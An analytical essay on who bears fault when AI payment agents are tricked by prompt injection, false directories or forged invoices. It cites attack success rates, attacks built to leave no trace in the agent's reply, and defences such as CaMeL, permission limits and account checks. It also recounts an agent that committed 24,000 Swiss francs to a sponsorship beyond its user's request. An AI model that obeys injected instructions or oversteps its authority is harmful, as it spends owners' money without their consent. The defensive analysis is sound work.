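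In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to blame that people cannot legally place on an AI. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, gave each two of four cases, and had them divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot be at fault in law and asked for a new division among the other three.

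When the AI was taken out of the case, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed it moved some of its share to the victim, the user or both. Much of this shift occurred because people often scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. But in 26 of 95 answers, the victim or user gained more than scaling would explain. One participant had given the AI 15% of the fault for leaking an author's unpublished novel. Without the AI, the participant cut the deployer's share from 40% to 30% and raised the author's from 10% to 25%. A business suing over a tricked agent could lose part of its damages if blame shifted to it in the same way.

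In one of the four cases, a scammer used a cloned voice to convince a man that kidnappers had taken his wife, and the man sent $100,000. But the scammer deceived a human, not an AI agent, and participants could not assign him any fault because he was not a party to the lawsuit. The case therefore cannot show how people weigh a deceiver's guilt against everyone else's.

Studies comparing how much people blame humans and machines give mixed results. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same mistakes. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that when a person and a machine shared control and both made a mistake, people were more likely to blame the person. In two surveys of 200 people each about advice on bail, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021)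 found that people blamed AI and human advisers about equally. Some of the variation may come from disagreement about whether a machine can be blamed. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people who thought machines could be blamed gave the AI about as much blame as its designer and its user.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people hold drivers responsible even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. People might judge the owner of an AI agent just as harshly for failing to stop a payment that the agent made two seconds after recording a doubt about it.

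None of these experiments included an outsider who deceives an AI agent, and there may be no such experiment yet. A useful one would describe the same £900 loss to every group of participants, but vary whether a clerk or an AI agent paid the invoice and whether the cause was a hidden instruction, a fake directory or a forged account number. Participants would also need to rate the fraudster's blame separately.

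## What care should an agent take with untrusted inputs?

An AI agent's owner or maker can be at fault for a fraudulent payment only if they could reasonably have prevented it. That depends on how easily outsiders can still fool agents and how much each precaution reduces the useful work an agent can do.

### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, dated 1 September, contains some of the most detailed recent figures. Its injection tests all resemble variant A, and an attempt succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden instruction.

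| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | not given |
| Known attacks, 37 scenarios | 15 | 1.0% | not given |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
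| Controlling a computer screen, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | none |

The test uses 1,804 known attacks that people submitted to public competitions run by Gray Swan, a security company. Gray Swan built the test with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some scenarios involve unwanted payments. In those where the model calls tools, as the invoice agent does, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts. For most leading models from other developers, the overall attack success rate within 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%, so an owner's choice of model can matter a great deal.

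A model can resist every attack on a fixed list and still fail against a new one. For the coding and screen tests, Gray Swan therefore used an automated attacker that had practised on the same scenarios. Anthropic considers this deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the exact set-up and risk detection if they try 200 times. But a fraudster can subscribe to a popular agent and practise on it.

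The results depend on the attacker as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. On a screen-control test without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Fable 5.1 has the opposite pattern, at least partly because Gray Swan has since trained a stronger attacker for coding. American government testers saw the same effect in January 2025, when their new attacks raised the success rate against one Claude model from 11% to 81%.

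The coding results also show that an owner may not get the model he chose. Anthropic's product passes some requests to an older model when a separate safeguard against hacking is triggered. In the harder coding test, attacks succeeded only when that older model replied, and never in the 2,826 replies from Fable 5.1.

The government institutes also supported a large public competition, which Dziemian and colleagues described in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (2026). The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. To count as successful, an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply, so an owner who read only that reply would not have noticed the attack.

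None of these figures covers variants B and C, in which the agent believes a false directory or a forged invoice. *Agents of Chaos* is slightly more relevant. It describes eleven case studies from tests that included impersonation and other social tricks, and in some of them agents obeyed people who were not their owners. But case studies don't show how often these tricks succeed. A court would have good evidence about hidden instructions but hardly any about forged invoices, even though they are much more common.

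### A flaw that may be permanent

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting a fix for prompt injection like the one that ended most SQL injection. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, because language models do not inherently distinguish commands from data.

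David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, by making it use the right person's permissions, but with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion the same month in a post about its Atlas browser, comparing prompt injection to scams and calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI advised designers in March 2026 to limit what an attacker can achieve after fooling the agent, because the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

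A maker might cite these statements in its defence, since failing to do the impossible isn't careless. But they also show that the maker knew about the danger. The law can expect precautions against a danger that nobody can remove, such as a fence around a swimming pool.

Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, rejects the common argument that a defence which works 99% of the time is good enough. He points out that databases would be unsafe if protection against SQL injection worked only that often. An attacker can try again. If a fraudster sends the same £900 invoice to 1,000 businesses and their agents resist it 99% of the time, about ten businesses will pay, and the fraudster will collect about £9,000.

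A 1% failure rate does not by itself show that anyone was careless, because negligence law does not require perfection. But people must take account of dangers they know about, including that fraudsters can send another thousand emails almost for free. An owner who knows that his agent will sometimes be deceived has a reason to add another safeguard.

### Whom the model should obey

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should take instructions only from its principals: Anthropic, the business running Claude, and the user. Documents, search results and tool results are not principals, so if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email and decide what to do based on what its principals want.

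OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions to its models by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Quoted text, attachments and tool results have no authority by default, and a model should treat any instructions in them "as information rather than instructions to follow". A user can delegate authority to a document, for example by asking the model to follow the steps in a manual.

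Under these rules, the agent in variant A should clearly ignore the hidden text and, ideally, tell the owner, because the text is an order from someone with no right to give one. If the agent obeys, it departs from its maker's specification, which would help a business argue that the product was defective or that its maker was careless. However, a maker that publishes an aim does not promise that the model will always meet it.

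In variants B and C, the directory's answer and the number printed on the forged invoice are information rather than instructions, and the rules leave the agent to decide whether to believe them. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but be sceptical of unreliable websites. This guidance may not help much with the fraudster's directory, which is designed to look well established.

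Instructions and information are also hard to separate in an invoice. "Please pay account 12345678" is an instruction, and the agent acts on it because the owner told it to pay invoices. "Our bank details have changed" is a statement of fact with the same practical effect. An agent that treats everything on the invoice as having no authority cannot do its job, but one that treats it all as covered by the owner's request lets the sender choose the account. The agent should treat the account number as the sender's claim and check it when enough money depends on it.

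### Separating the plan from the reading

Some defences do not depend on the model's ability to recognise a trick. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It splits the agent's work between two models and an ordinary program. For the £900 invoice it would work roughly as follows:

1. The first model sees only the owner's request to pay the supplier's latest invoice if it matches an order. It writes a short plan in computer code, without having read the invoice.
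2. A second model reads the invoice and fills in the values that the plan needs, such as the amount. It has no tools, so it cannot send a payment or add a step.
3. The program carries out the plan and keeps a record of where each value came from.
4. Before each action, the program checks that record against fixed rules. One rule might forbid payments to an account number that came from an email.

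The hidden order in variant A cannot add a payment to the plan, because the plan existed before either model read the order. It might still affect a value that the second model returns, so the rule in the last step is essential. That rule would also stop variant C, even though CaMeL cannot detect that the number is false. In variant B, the outcome depends on whether the owner's rules treat the directory as a trusted source. CaMeL prevents an outsider from choosing the agent's actions, but a person still has to decide which sources of fact are good enough.

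Debenedetti and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks that include email and banking. With its security guarantee in place, the design completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens as that agent. The loss of flexibility should matter little for paying routine invoices, because every payment follows much the same plan. It would matter more for an assistant that has to read a message before choosing its next step.

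### Limiting the agent's powers

Even if some attacks succeed, a deployer can limit what the attackers gain. David C advises designers to imagine giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The invoice agent's owner limited each payment to £1,000, but if he set no limit on the total, a fraudster with the agent's access could make repeated payments of £999 until the account was empty. A daily limit would cap the loss without blocking payments on an ordinary day.

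David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes material from someone, its permissions should drop to those of that person. A supplier has no right to move money out of its customer's account, so an agent that has read a supplier's email could prepare a payment but not send it.

Meta proposed a slightly looser rule in October 2025. Under Meta's rule, an agent should combine no more than two of three things: reading untrusted material, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and taking actions that change something or communicate with outsiders. An agent that needs all three should have a human supervisor or another reliable check. The invoice agent needs all three, so it should not pay strangers' invoices unsupervised under either rule.

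AgentDojo (2024) tested a simple version of this approach. Before reading any untrusted material, the agent chose the tools it needed for the task and lost access to the rest. The success rate of attacks fell from about 58% to 7%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The method does less for an agent whose ordinary task is to make payments, because it has to keep the payment tool. Such an agent needs limits on how it uses that tool, such as a list of approved accounts.

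### Checking somewhere else

When a supplier appears to have changed banks, a careful clerk calls to confirm. The call works only if the clerk gets the number from a source the fraudster could not have supplied. Apache, the oil company in the insurance case, did call, but it used the number on the fraudsters' letter.

An agent can start with a simpler check, in which a small program outside the model compares the account the agent is about to pay with the one the business last paid for the same supplier. If they differ, the program holds the payment until someone has contacted the supplier using details from the business's own records. The comparison catches all three variants because the payment goes to an unfamiliar account whether the model obeyed a hidden order or believed a fake directory or a forged invoice.

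Checking an invoice's bank details against earlier records can't help with a new supplier, who has none. It also delays payment to honest suppliers who have changed banks, some of whom may need the money that week. AgentDojo does not measure this delay, because its tasks take place entirely in software and nobody has to wait for a reply.

### Asking a person

A deployer can also require a human to approve payments above a certain size. The owner in the invoice case set that limit at £1,000, so a fraudster would ask for £900 to avoid the check.

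User approval is a weak safeguard if users don't pay attention to what they approve. Penligent reports Anthropic's finding that users approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may well stop reading them.

Frequent false alarms make this worse. Suppose one email in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, and a detector catches 95% of those but flags 1% of legitimate emails. Out of 100,000 emails, it flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. In AgentDojo's tests, a detector that stopped the agent at suspicious text cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but the agent completed only 41% of its ordinary tasks, down from 69%.

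The agent should also word its request so that the owner knows what to check. "This account is different from the one you paid last month" is more useful than "Approve payment of £900?", which gives him no reason to hesitate. An agent that asks only when something has changed will ask much less often.

### The Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand gave courts a way of weighing such costs in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo of flour while the employee in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

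B < P × L.

Hand held that the barge's owner should have had someone on board during working hours, and he reduced what the owner could recover from the companies that had set the barge adrift. The owner's position therefore resembles that of a business that wants someone else to pay for a loss it could have helped to prevent.

Few precautions work every time, so P is best understood as how much the precaution reduces the probability of loss. The numbers in the following example are invented. Telephoning a supplier before paying costs £5 in staff time and delay, and exposes a fraud nine times out of ten. One in 50 changes of bank details is fraudulent, but only one in 10,000 invoices with unchanged details is.

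| Payment | Chance of fraud | Average loss a £5 call prevents | Is the call due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £900, new bank details | 2% | 0.02 × 0.9 × £900 = £16.20 | Yes |
| £100, new bank details | 2% | 0.02 × 0.9 × £100 = £1.80 | No |
| £900, unchanged details | 0.01% | 0.0001 × 0.9 × £900 = £0.08 | No |

The first result does not depend much on the guess about fraud. When £900 is at stake, a call is worth making even if only one change in 160 is fraudulent. The second result is less secure. If the supplier bills £100 every month and takes three months to notice that it has not been paid, the loss is £300. The call then prevents an average loss of £5.40, which makes it barely worth making.

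Fraudsters also respond to precautions, whereas mooring a barge well does not change the storm. On these numbers, a call about a single payment is worth making if the payment is above about £278. If every business adopted that threshold, fraudsters would start sending invoices for £270, and more than one in 50 of the smaller changes would be fraudulent. A deployer should therefore review the threshold regularly and limit the total that the agent can send to new accounts.

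English courts weigh similar factors without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club was not negligent when a ball hit a woman in the road outside, because balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years. American courts seldom put numbers into Hand's formula either, usually because nobody has them. Banks and large makers probably do have figures on how often changes to bank details are fraudulent, and a claimant should ask for them.

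The same arithmetic helps to decide who should take a precaution. Suppose it costs a maker £200,000 to build the account comparison into its product. For one small business with a 1% chance each year of losing £900, a feature that prevents 80% of such losses is worth £7.20 a year, so nobody would expect the business to build it. For a maker with 50,000 such customers, the feature prevents losses of £360,000 a year. The maker should build it, and each customer should leave it switched on. (These figures are invented too.)

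A maker could be liable for omitting such a feature even if no competitor offers it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Hand held these owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A comparison of two account numbers is at least as available to makers now as radios were to tug owners then. CaMeL is a harder case because it is a research design that completes fewer tasks and uses more tokens, so it may not yet be a reasonable precaution for every product.

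### Duties of the agent, the deployer and the maker

An agent can't owe a legal duty, but a court can ask how a reasonably designed agent would have behaved. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard to define the developer's duty of care. Its four parts are constraint verification, epistemic transparency, runtime grounding and forensic logging. Under this standard, an agent handling the £900 invoice would check the payment against the owner's limits, say what it had not verified, ask before going beyond its task, and keep a record that a court could use.

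One of Yao's examples shows why an agent should ask its user even when nobody tricks it. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao would use the interaction record to find where an agent departed from the task its user had authorised.

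That test works for variant A, where the agent leaves its task as soon as it obeys the hidden order. In variants B and C, the agent never leaves its task, since it was told to pay the supplier and tried to. None of Yao's four examples involves an outsider who gives the agent false information. A reasonable agent therefore also needs a duty to check a factual claim when an error would be serious and the check is easy. For a changed account number, this means contacting the supplier through details that did not come with the invoice. An agent that records a doubt in a log nobody reads and pays two seconds later has not met that duty. It should hold the payment and raise the doubt with someone who can act on it.

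The deployer decides how much an attacker can gain. A careful deployer gives the agent an account with a limited balance, caps its total daily payments and lets it pay only approved accounts. The deployer also names someone to answer the agent's questions, because if nobody reads its requests for confirmation, the agent will either stop working or go ahead without an answer. How much more care the deployer must take depends on whose money is at risk. A bookkeeping firm must weigh the loss of its client's £900 as if the money were its own, and should be able to afford more checking than a shopkeeper with ten invoices a month.

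David C advises deployers to record tool requests and watch for failed ones, since an attacker may need several attempts to succeed. A small business is unlikely to do this itself, so the duty better fits the maker, which can look for the same pattern across thousands of customers.

The maker should also test the product as customers receive it, including any older model that sometimes answers in place of the advertised one. It should publish results for payments as well as coding, and test its agents with forged invoices and false directories, not just hidden instructions. It should make the default settings safe, because many owners will never change them. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. A maker that claims this encourages customers to skip their own precautions, and a court could reasonably hold it to a higher standard for that.

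### Too much suspicion

Owners buy agents to avoid handling small invoices themselves. An agent that questions every document sends that work back to them, and one that waits for certainty before paying will never pay anyone. Suspicion also delays payment to some honest people more than others. A self-employed plumber who has just opened a new bank account has to wait, while a large supplier with years of matching invoices is paid at once.

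This objection is a good reason to reject a duty to verify everything, and Hand's formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose three out of 100 invoices show new bank details and each is for £900. On the invented figures above, calling about those three costs £15, while calling about all 100 costs £500 and prevents hardly any more fraud. The agent can pay the other 97 without a call. A business can also be fairer to the plumber by calling the same day.

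Some frauds will get past every check that was worth making. A fraudster might take over a supplier's telephone line as well as its email, or spend months building a record as a genuine supplier before sending a false bill. A human clerk would probably pay in those cases too. If the agent pays even though its deployer and maker took reasonable precautions, neither has been careless, and the business needs a claim that does not depend on fault.
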